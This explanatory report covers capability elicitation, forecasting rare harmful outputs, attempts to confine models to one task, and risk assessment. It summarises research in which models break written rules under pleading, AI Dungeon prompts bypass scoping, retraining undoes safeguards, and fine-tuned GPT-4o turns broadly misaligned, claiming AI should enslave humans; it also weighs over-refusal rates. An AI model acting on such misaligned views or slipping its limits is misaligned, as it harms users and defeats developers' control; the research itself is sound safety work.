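The best input format for one model may be a poor one for another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that also accepts images, beat Veo 3 on small mazes drawn with text characters but generally struggled when given the mazes as images.

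Wiedemer and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, since a better prompt or picture might produce more successes. This is reasonable for mazes, where a random path would rarely succeed. A score of zero in twelve attempts is weak evidence that the model cannot do a task, because a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would fail all twelve about 54 per cent of the time.

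The scores measure two models working together, so it is less clear which one solved the tasks. Google's service passes each prompt through a language model that rewrites it before Veo receives it. The researchers think this rewriter probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku puzzles. They therefore gave the images from several important tasks, including the mazes, to Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. It could not solve them reliably, so Veo probably contributed to those solutions.

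Veo 3's abilities are also uneven, so a user who had seen it solve a maze could easily expect too much of it on other tasks. It did worse than chance on visual analogies that involved rotating or reflecting an object. A separate study of 12 kinds of reasoning, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), found that Veo 3 often failed when the object it had to find was small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

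### Two test harnesses on one day

When a test takes many steps, the input format includes what the model can still see of its earlier work. A program called a harness passes observations from the test to the model, passes the model's actions back, and determines what carries over from one step to the next.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts models in unfamiliar games without instructions, and they have to work out the rules and goals by playing. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when the harness kept the model's reasoning between steps and condensed the history when it grew long. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

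On September 3, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Harness | What carries over between steps | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

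Astra's higher-scoring run also cost less, so higher spending doesn't explain the extra 37 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the standard harness, while Astra scored 99.9 per cent in a different one. Many reports compared the two scores despite this difference, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did too. Switching from Sol to Astra in the standard harness accounts for 55 points of the 92-point gap, and changing Astra's harness accounts for the other 37.

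The standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies because every model is tested under the same conditions. The higher score better reflects what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools. Anyone assessing a model's risks needs the higher score, since users will choose whatever set-up works best.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach

These cases don't show whether a model can learn an ability during training before ordinary prompts can elicit it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) looked for this in small image models in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, continuing earlier work by Okawa and colleagues on coloured shapes. They trained diffusion models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted the models for small blue circles, which were not in the training images.

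With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while the others failed to. The prompts gave colours as amounts of red, green and blue, so the researchers exaggerated the colour by replacing (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) with the stronger blue (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). With this change, all five runs produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps. Adjusting the numbers inside the network in the direction of "blue" worked from about the same point.

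None of these methods worked before that point. If they had, a strong enough push towards blue might have produced the right picture even if the model could not vary size and colour separately.

Park and colleagues conclude that the models first learned to vary size and colour independently, and later learned to connect ordinary prompts to that ability. To check this, they inserted the part of a fully trained network that processes the prompt into copies saved earlier in training. The earlier copies could then draw the right images from ordinary prompts, starting at about the same point in training as with the other two methods. So these copies could already draw the circles and had mainly lacked a way to interpret the prompt.

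Incomplete captions can widen the gap. In another experiment, the researchers removed the word "red" from half the captions for red triangles, then asked the models for blue triangles. Three of five runs still failed with ordinary prompts after 2,000 steps, but every run succeeded with exaggerated colours after about 1,000.

One model trained on photographs of celebrities could not draw women with hats from ordinary prompts, even after 2 million training steps. It could do so from about 500,000 steps if the researchers adjusted its internal values. This is weaker evidence of an ability, because the researchers changed the network itself instead of finding an input that worked.

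Neither the loss nor the ordinary accuracy score showed when the ability to combine size and colour had formed. A forecast of when an ability will appear therefore has to specify the prompt as well as the training recipe. The ability to produce small blue circles could appear at 6,000 steps, at 8,000 steps or never, depending on the prompt and the run. Most of this evidence comes from simple artificial images, and Park and colleagues only hypothesise that the finding extends to large models.

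### Estimating rare behaviour from limited tests

A test can also miss behaviour that ordinary inputs produce only very rarely. Suppose a model behaves in a certain way on one query in a million, and each query is independent.

| Number of queries | Expected number of cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

If an ability appears in one in a million queries, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 99 per cent chance of never seeing it, but it will appear about ten times in 10 million user queries. If no cases appear in 10,000 tests, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to about 3,000 cases in 10 million queries.

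The calculation treats all queries alike, but some are far more likely than others to produce the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to make forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to that query shows the behaviour. They then extrapolate from how the highest probabilities grow as the set of queries gets larger.

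If one query in n has an elicitation probability of at least pₙ, their method assumes that for large n

$$-\log p_n = \frac{K}{n^{c}}$$

where K and c are positive constants. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's programming score, with the number of queries in place of compute. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. Taking logarithms again turns the formula into a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

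In the following invented example, −log pₙ falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in n, and the developer has tested 1,000 queries.

| Proportion of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 63,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,900 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,200 (forecast) |

Measuring a probability of one in a million by sampling would take millions of answers. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose a specific harmful answer and multiplied the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens. This is fast, but it leaves out answers that express the same content in different words.

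They tested the method on Anthropic models, using automatically generated requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which applied the same double logarithm and then fitted a bell curve to all the test queries, was off by a factor of about 250.

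The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. These large misses mostly involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was less than 0.02. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

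In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled many answers to each query and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. Their predictions were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half 75 per cent of the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities, the chance that a single query produces a given behaviour, with fewer samples. The method draws answers from an altered copy of the model that shows the behaviour more often, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

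Suppose that 50 of 500 answers from the copy show the behaviour, and that each of the 50 is a thousand times less likely under the original. Each counts as a thousandth of a case, so the estimated rate is 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour.

In their experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce about the same estimates. The comparison is less informative for very rare behaviour, because the ordinary estimates, based on 10,000 answers per query, are unreliable at low rates. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

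A short test can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. On 313 requests that a model ought to refuse, two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent when the researchers took one answer per request. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 per cent. An automatic judge marked the answers, and even rare errors by the judge could inflate the results at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, it would report at least one harmful answer for about 63 per cent of requests to a perfectly safe model.

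Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, it rose from about one in a million to about one in five, although the meaning had hardly changed.

Because of this sensitivity, the accuracy of any forecast from a sample of queries depends on which queries people send later. Jones and colleagues assume that users' later queries will resemble the test queries, and they note that people may adapt their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the worst probabilities in a held-out set of queries. But they had split the reworded requests at random, so almost every held-out query was a new wording of a request in the test set. New kinds of request would be harder to forecast.

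In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define the rate of a rare behaviour relative to a stated distribution of prompts, which makes explicit that the rate depends on the inputs. They use a mathematical procedure to generate prompts and estimate how often models respond with extremely long or repetitive text. They reach the rare cases in stages. If 10 per cent of prompts produce a long answer, 10 per cent of those produce a much longer one, and 20 per cent of those pass the final threshold, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent.

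Their estimates varied substantially when they changed the distribution of prompts. They therefore recommend using the rates to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often real users will see the behaviour.

### What better prompts and training data can explain

Researchers can narrow the gap between a model's measured and actual abilities by putting more work into elicitation. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automatic search to try to improve on the sentence that Kojima and colleagues had published. The search found a longer version of the same instruction, which raised the MultiArith score from 78.7 to 82.0 per cent and the GSM8K score from 40.7 to 43.0 per cent. These gains are small compared with the original improvement, so further rewording of that sentence could apparently add little.

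Other kinds of elicitation raised scores much further. When Kojima and colleagues gave the model eight worked examples, it scored 93.0 per cent on MultiArith. With PaLM, taking the most common of several sampled answers raised the GSM8K score from 43.0 to 70.1 per cent. When one method stops helping, a developer therefore can't conclude that the model has no further abilities to elicit.

Developers can also look for inconsistent results. OpenAI investigated its harness because Sol scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3 even though it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. Once developers know a prompt works, they can train models to respond the same way without it. Today's reasoning models write out their working by default, so the five-word sentence no longer reveals much.

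Some abilities would be less surprising if people outside the company could inspect the training data. OpenAI researchers later disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining text included chess games in standard notation, all between players rated 1800 or higher. If the text for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct contained similar games, its ability to play chess is much easier to explain. Someone who knew about those games could have guessed that the model would play chess and which format to try.

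Some of Veo 3's abilities may also come from examples in its training data. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that it handles green backgrounds well because green screens are so common in video. Google didn't set maze-solving as a training goal, but the web has many videos of people solving mazes, and some may have been in the training data. Kojima and colleagues acknowledge that the training data for the models they tested was not public, but they think memorisation is an unlikely explanation because the added sentence helped several models on many kinds of problem.

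Uninspected data can also lead to unexpected failures. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some GPT-3 models could not repeat certain strings of text. When a user asked a model to repeat one Reddit username, it replied with an unrelated word. The username had its own token in the model's vocabulary, probably because it was common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary. But it seems to have been so rare in the training text that the model learned almost nothing about it. Developers could find many of these "glitch tokens" before training by counting how often each token occurs in the training text.

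## Attempts to confine a general-purpose model to one task

A company that wants to use a language model for a single job can't forbid everything else the model might do, because nobody has a complete list. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) go further in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, writing that emergence makes it "impossible for a system to be scoped to a fixed task". If they are right, no developer could truthfully say that a product built on a general-purpose model does only one thing.

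### Four tests of generality

Uuk and colleagues wrote while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. The draft definition of a general-purpose system was so broad that it might have covered simple statistical methods such as linear regression. In one survey, 45 per cent of European start-ups said their products met it, and another 13 per cent weren't sure. The rival definitions mostly depended on whether a system can do many distinct tasks, so Uuk and colleagues compared four ways to test this.

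| Test | What a regulator would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many tasks on an official list the system could do | The list goes out of date |
| Performance | How well the system does those tasks | Someone has to choose the measures and the pass mark, and developers could misrepresent their results |
| Adaptability | How easily the system takes on new tasks, given instructions, examples or further training | Not every general-purpose system adapts in this way |
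| Emergence | Whether the system gains new abilities as it is scaled up | Regulators can't always identify such systems in advance |

They suggest that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any of the four tests.

The result of the first test depends on how finely someone divides work into tasks. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, lists about 19,500 tasks but only about 300 broader activities. It treats recommending economic policies and advising on them as separate tasks. The second test is needed because a crude autocomplete program could in theory write a long report, but it would write it badly.

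Uuk and colleagues make the claim of impossibility under the fourth test. They base it on abilities that appear only in larger models and abilities that stay hidden until someone supplies the right input. They are more cautious in the rest of their discussion, saying that a system may be general-purpose even if nobody has observed emergence in it, and that it is too early to tell whether emergence will last as a way to classify systems.

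### AI Dungeon

Uuk and colleagues take their main example of a failed attempt to limit a model to one task from Ganguli and colleagues. It is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose makers customised GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players could type whatever they liked, and some found prompts that made the game do other things. Uuk and colleagues say that these prompts gave access to all of GPT-3's capabilities, but they give no measurements, so it is unclear how well the game did at other tasks.

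They discuss the game under adaptability, which seems right because the failure did not depend on emergence. People already knew that GPT-3 could answer questions and write essays. Players could reach these abilities because customising the model had not removed them and the game accepted and produced any text. A model whose abilities had all improved smoothly and predictably with scale would have caused the same problem.

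### The model and the system around it

The strong claim equates a system with the model inside it. Suppose a company builds a spam filter from a large language model. The model may be able to write poetry or explain chemistry, but the surrounding program accepts only the label "spam" or "not spam" from it. If the company later installs a model with surprising new abilities, the filter will still give one of those two labels.

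The number of possible outputs gives a rough idea of how tightly a system is confined. The last row below assumes that the model chooses from 50,000 tokens.

| System | Possible outputs for one input | Information in one output |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 2 | 1 bit |
| Program that sends letters to one of 50 departments | 50 | 5.6 bits |
| Assistant that writes 100 tokens | About 10⁴⁷⁰ | Up to 1,561 bits |

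Even the spam filter isn't perfectly confined. Someone might write an email that makes the model use its label to answer an unrelated yes-or-no question. But the sender would need to see the label and would get only one bit per email, so a single 100-token answer could take more than 1,500 emails. A confined filter can also still make mistakes, such as discarding a job offer.

The strong claim therefore needs four premises:

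- The model has abilities that its developers haven't found.
- Some input that the system accepts will bring them out.
- The system can pass on the results, either as text or as actions.
- No safeguard can prevent this unless its designers know about the abilities beforehand.

Emergence supports only the first premise. The third premise is false for the spam filter, so the claim is not true of every system. But an assistant that reads and writes free text, searches the web and runs programs easily satisfies the second and third, so for that kind of system the argument depends on the fourth.

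The fourth premise is doubtful in principle. A list of forbidden abilities fails if it is incomplete, but a rule can instead list the permitted requests and refuse all others. An airline could limit its assistant to questions about flights without knowing whether the model understands organic chemistry. It would still need a reliable way to recognise those questions, however customers word them. Some permitted tasks are also so broad that the limit restricts little. For example, an assistant confined to programming can still write any program within its abilities.

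Emergence with scale describes differences between models, so a finished model won't acquire an ability just because larger models have it. It may still do new things when someone gives it a new kind of input, connects it to a tool or trains it further. A company that replaces its model with a larger one has to test the whole system again.

Whether a free-text system can be confined well enough is therefore a practical question, and researchers have tested several methods.

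### Written instructions

The easiest method is to tell the model what it may do. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this on GPT-4 and Llama-3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that supports doctors' decisions if the software gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, particularly in an emergency. The researchers told each model that it was not an authorised medical device, and that it could support a health professional's judgement but not replace or direct it.

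The researchers then asked about preventive care, which should have been easy to handle within the rules, and then about an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or a severe allergic reaction. Finally, they added a plea from someone claiming to be an intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each of five medical scenarios five times, so each percentage below comes from 25 answers. A second version of the experiment added 48 examples of permitted and forbidden output from the FDA's guidance.

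| Request | Instruction | Answers like a medical device's, GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Either version | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | Short | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency | With 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | Short | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea | With 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The examples made no overall difference in the emergencies, and with them Llama-3 broke the rules more often after the plea, in 19 answers instead of 9. That increase comes from only five scenarios, so it might not recur with others. The failure in emergencies is much clearer, since GPT-4 gave a diagnosis or treatment directive every time the researchers asked for help, without any attempt to trick it.

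The zeros for preventive care are based only on the final answers. In a few runs with the short instruction, Llama-3 began to give forbidden advice before an apology replaced it on the screen. A safeguard offers limited protection if it removes an answer after the user has begun to read it.

It is debatable whether the models should have followed the rule. Some of the forbidden advice, such as starting CPR or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, was appropriate for any bystander, and withholding it might have led to a death. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, although their table shows Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, neither of which it treats. The experiment shows that a model can break a written rule when there is a strong reason to help. It is weaker evidence about a rule against answering irrelevant requests,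 where there is less reason to break the rule.

The researchers tested 2024 models and did not try other wordings of the instruction. Martin and Peile (2026) raise the same concern about a newer product, arguing in *AI in Medicine* that ChatGPT Health lacks real safeguards against widespread use beyond its intended purpose.

### Training a model to decline

Researchers at IBM tested more thorough methods on the simpler problem of irrelevant requests. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, took models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tried to make them do certain kinds of task and refuse all others. They usually had 2,048 examples of permitted requests and 2,048 of forbidden ones. They compared these methods:

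- An instruction told the model which tasks to do and to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that." All the other methods used this instruction too.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to give correct answers to permitted requests and the refusal to forbidden ones.
- Preference training showed the model both responses to each request and taught it to favour the right one.
- A probe left the model unchanged. A small separate network read the model's internal values and decided whether to accept the request.
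- Circuit breakers changed the model so that its internal values on forbidden requests no longer resembled the original ones. The model then tended to produce gibberish, such as one word repeated over and over.

In one experiment, Mistral-7B was allowed to do six kinds of language task, including summarising and judging whether a review is positive. The forbidden requests in its training data were all arithmetic problems or simple functions to evaluate. The last column shows how often it refused other kinds of forbidden request.

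| Method | Score on permitted tasks (0 to 1) | Permitted requests refused | Forbidden requests refused, kinds seen in training | Forbidden requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |
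| Probe | Not reported | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning worked almost perfectly on the kinds of request it had covered, but it did worse than the instruction alone on new kinds. The model had apparently learned to refuse arithmetic rather than everything outside its job. This is a problem for developers who can't foresee what users will ask. Training on more varied examples of forbidden requests may partly solve it, since this greatly improved fine-tuning in other experiments.

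Fine-tuning also nearly doubled the score on the permitted tasks, so confining a model need not make it worse at them. The scores are only a rough guide, because for most tasks they measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and the fine-tuned model had trained on answers in the same style. The score with circuit breakers was the same as with the instruction.

Refusing legitimate requests is the more serious problem. Suppose a service receives 900 permitted requests and 100 forbidden ones of new kinds. At the rates in the table, the probe would wrongly refuse 171 permitted requests and let 9 forbidden ones through. Fine-tuning would wrongly refuse only 9 but let 72 forbidden ones through. A shop would probably choose fine-tuning, since an assistant that occasionally writes a poem does little harm. A company worried about dangerous requests might prefer the probe, if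 its customers would tolerate the extra refusals.

The trade-off varied with the task. When the researchers reversed the experiment, so that the model was allowed to do only the arithmetic and function problems, the probe wrongly refused 4 per cent of permitted requests and caught 93 per cent of the new kinds of forbidden request. Circuit breakers caught 96 per cent. Fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers wrongly refused 26 per cent of permitted requests, while fine-tuning alone refused none.

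Yunis and colleagues could also draw fairly fine distinctions, such as allowing a model to summarise news but not other texts. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. These results are for ordinary requests. When the researchers disguised requests or tried to mislead the model, the instruction and ordinary fine-tuning did badly. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, but no method was close to perfect.

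One reason may be that some of the methods change little inside the model. Fine-tuning and preference training mostly altered its internal values near the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers altered them throughout. A model that refuses a task may also still be able to do it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who can retrain a model can consistently undo existing safeguards of this general kind within several hundred training steps. Anyone can do this to a model whose parameters are public, but outsiders can't do it to one that stays on its developer's servers.

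### Making a smaller, narrower model

A developer could avoid the problem by training a model only on the task it will perform, so that it never gains the other abilities. This works in many fields. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to be trained on the whole web. But Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found in *On the creation of narrow AI* that this approach can fail when a hard skill depends on easier ones.

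The researchers extended the odd-or-even task from the research on the quantization model. In the new version, small networks received strings of 64 ones and zeros. The task had four easy subtasks, each with its own four positions to check, and a combined task that used all 16. The networks had to learn which positions to check.

| Training data | Networks that learned the combined task |
|---|---|
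| Combined task only | 0 of 40 |
| Combined task and the four easy ones | 27 of 40 |

Each network could train on up to 2 billion examples, but most of the successful ones needed fewer than 200 million, and only a fifth of those were of the combined task. The broader training probably helped because partial knowledge doesn't improve a network's score on the combined task. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions is still right only half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four-position subtasks only has to combine their four answers.

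Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show an equally strong effect. If they do, training a general model and then removing what isn't needed may sometimes be the best way to get a narrow expert.

The researchers tried to confine networks to one task by pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. They trained networks on two separate combined tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first. The second task often survived in part. After they had pruned as much as they could without losing the first task, a little extra training often brought back some ability at the second. How much came back depended heavily on the random seed. Most of the neurons had not specialised in one task, so the researchers couldn't remove one task without affecting the other.

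The researchers then added a stage of training on the wanted task alone, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero. This let them delete more neurons without losing the wanted task, and they couldn't recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. The result is encouraging, but it comes from tiny networks on an artificial task.

They also compared pruning with distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". In one test, the goal was to recognise handwritten even digits with 97 per cent accuracy. The original network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7 per cent accuracy. For a given network size, pruning took less data than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning could reliably reach the target with fewer than 25 neurons.

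Pruning also worked best for a language model specialised in Python. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B and trained what remained on Python files. Its loss on Python rose sharply after pruning, but a fairly small amount of training brought it back down. Models of the same size that were trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model needed more data to reach the same loss.

It is doubtful whether this made the model narrow. After the extra training, deleting randomly chosen parts worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. If the model had kept its knowledge of Python in one place, random deletions should have done more damage than targeted ones. Michaud and colleagues didn't test what the pruned digit and language models could still do outside their tasks. Their comparisons therefore show how to make a smaller specialized model efficiently,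 but not how to make one that can do nothing else.

They end by asking whether a general model's ability comes from a large collection of separate skills, as the quantization model supposes, or from one general method that it applies to everything. The whole approach depends on the answer. If the skills are separate, it should be possible to copy out the few that a task needs. If the model relies on one general method, a narrow model may never be as good at its one task as a general model is.

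### Leaving a subject out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried only to keep a general-purpose model from learning about one dangerous subject. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a technical word list and keeps any document with too few of them to be flagged, about 92 per cent of the text. A small language model then classifies the rest as text to keep or remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training text and 9 per cent of the text used in a final training stage.

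The researchers asked harmless questions about related biology to measure the result without using dangerous information. The usual test is a poor measure, because always choosing the longest of the four options gets 46 per cent right. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on subjects unrelated to biology.

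The filtered models also still lacked the missing knowledge after the researchers retrained them on about 300 million tokens from that subject, over 10,000 steps. By the researchers' estimate, the models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best earlier safeguards. Training on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breakers, but it didn't restore the filtered knowledge. However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06 per cent of the models' original training data, so someone with more data and computing power could presumably teach them the subject.

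Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a summary of a relevant scientific paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breakers prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the information could often read it without the model's help. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, its ability to use supplied information can be useful, because the developer could give only trusted researchers access to a database on the subject.

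They also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones, thinking a misinformed model would be harder to retrain. This didn't work better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the test.

Like a list of forbidden abilities, filtering can only exclude subjects that someone names before training starts. It probably works best for factual knowledge. A developer can find the documents that mention a particular virus, but it would be much harder to find all the documents that teach a model to plan or persuade. To confine a model to one task, a developer would instead have to keep only the text that the task needs. That risks the failure that Michaud and colleagues saw, in which networks trained only on the hard task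 never learned it.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Fine-tuning a model for one task can also change how it behaves on others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

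It also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans and advice that was harmful or illegal. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with none of the original model's. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

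The fine-tuning changed the model's conduct more than its abilities. The original GPT-4o could presumably have written the same sentences for a villain in a story, but the fine-tuned model wrote them without being asked to portray a villain. It still usually declined openly harmful requests, so the fine-tuning hadn't broken its refusals in general.

Comparison models trained in the same way on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the training examples matters as well as their content. A company therefore has little reason to expect this misalignment if it fine-tunes a model on good examples of its task, but it might see it if the examples contain subtly bad advice. Other researchers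 have produced it by training models on poor medical and financial advice, at rates of up to 40 per cent.

The tests used only eight main questions, another AI model judged the answers, and Betley and colleagues caution that the results may not predict real harm. Misaligned answers became more common when the researchers asked for answers in the form of computer code, like the training examples. A developer who tests a specialised model only with ordinary conversation could therefore miss the problem.

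Some remedies look promising. In one study, misalignment appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure, and further training on a fairly small number of good examples greatly reduced it. Stopping training early was less promising, because the model's misalignment and its skill at the task developed together.

Distillation may pass this behaviour from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and found that training on the rest could still make a model misaligned. A developer who distils a narrow model from a general one therefore needs to check how the teacher behaves, because inspecting the training examples may not reveal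 the problem.

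## Risk assessment and law when a system's abilities are not fully known

A safety engineer usually begins by listing what a product is for and what could go wrong with it. The engineer then estimates how likely each hazard is and how much harm it would do, and adds up the results:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i \times h_i$$

Here pᵢ is the probability that hazard i happens over some period, and hᵢ is the harm if it does. Suppose a company assesses a coding assistant this way (the figures are invented for this example).

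| Hazard | Chance in a year | Cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code that a customer uses | 30% | £20,000 | £6,000 |
| Deletes a customer's files | 10% | £50,000 | £5,000 |
| Reveals one customer's data to another | 2% | £500,000 | £10,000 |

The total is £21,000 a year. Suppose the model can also break into other companies' servers, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone uses it to do £10 million of damage. This adds £100,000, almost five times the total for everything on the list. But the company's estimate stays at £21,000 because nobody there knew about the ability. More careful estimates of the three listed hazards would still leave it out.

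The method suits a spam filter, which can do little that is unexpected because it has only two possible outputs. It is much less suitable for a system that accepts any text and can run programs.

### The unexpected capabilities problem

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable general models that could threaten public safety. Such a model may gain a dangerous ability that its developers didn't predict, and they may then fail to notice it because they can't test for every task the model might do. *Frontier AI Regulation* calls this the "unexpected capabilities problem".

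A risk assessment made before a model's release gradually goes out of date. Customers fine-tune the model on their own data, users discover better prompts, and developers connect it to search engines and other tools. The model can therefore do more a year after release than on the first day, even if its parameters haven't changed.

Anderljung and colleagues point out that unknown abilities make two other problems worse. Developers already struggle to stop people misusing a released model, and it is even harder to guard against an ability they don't know about. Models also spread quickly. When Meta gave researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model in 2023, other people posted them online within a week. If a model turns out to be dangerous after its parameters have been posted, nobody can recall it.

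Rules for particular sectors, such as hospitals or power stations, would not cover much of this risk, because a criminal who finds a dangerous ability would use it outside those sectors. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want safety duties to begin during development, and to cover models that could have dangerous abilities as well as those that are known to.

The definition excludes narrow models, including dangerous ones. In one experiment, researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced over 40,000 candidates. The danger of such a system is easy to foresee, so a law aimed at that danger would suit it better.

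Part of their evidence is published reports of sudden jumps in test scores, which other researchers dispute. But most of the argument would still hold if every ability improved smoothly. The company with the coding assistant never tested for server attacks, so it would have missed them even if the model had become good at them gradually.

### Working backwards from the harm

Nobody can list everything a language model might be able to do. Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by starting with a harm, such as the deaths of thousands of people, and asking what a model would have to do to cause it, because there are far fewer ways to cause that harm than things a model might be able to do.

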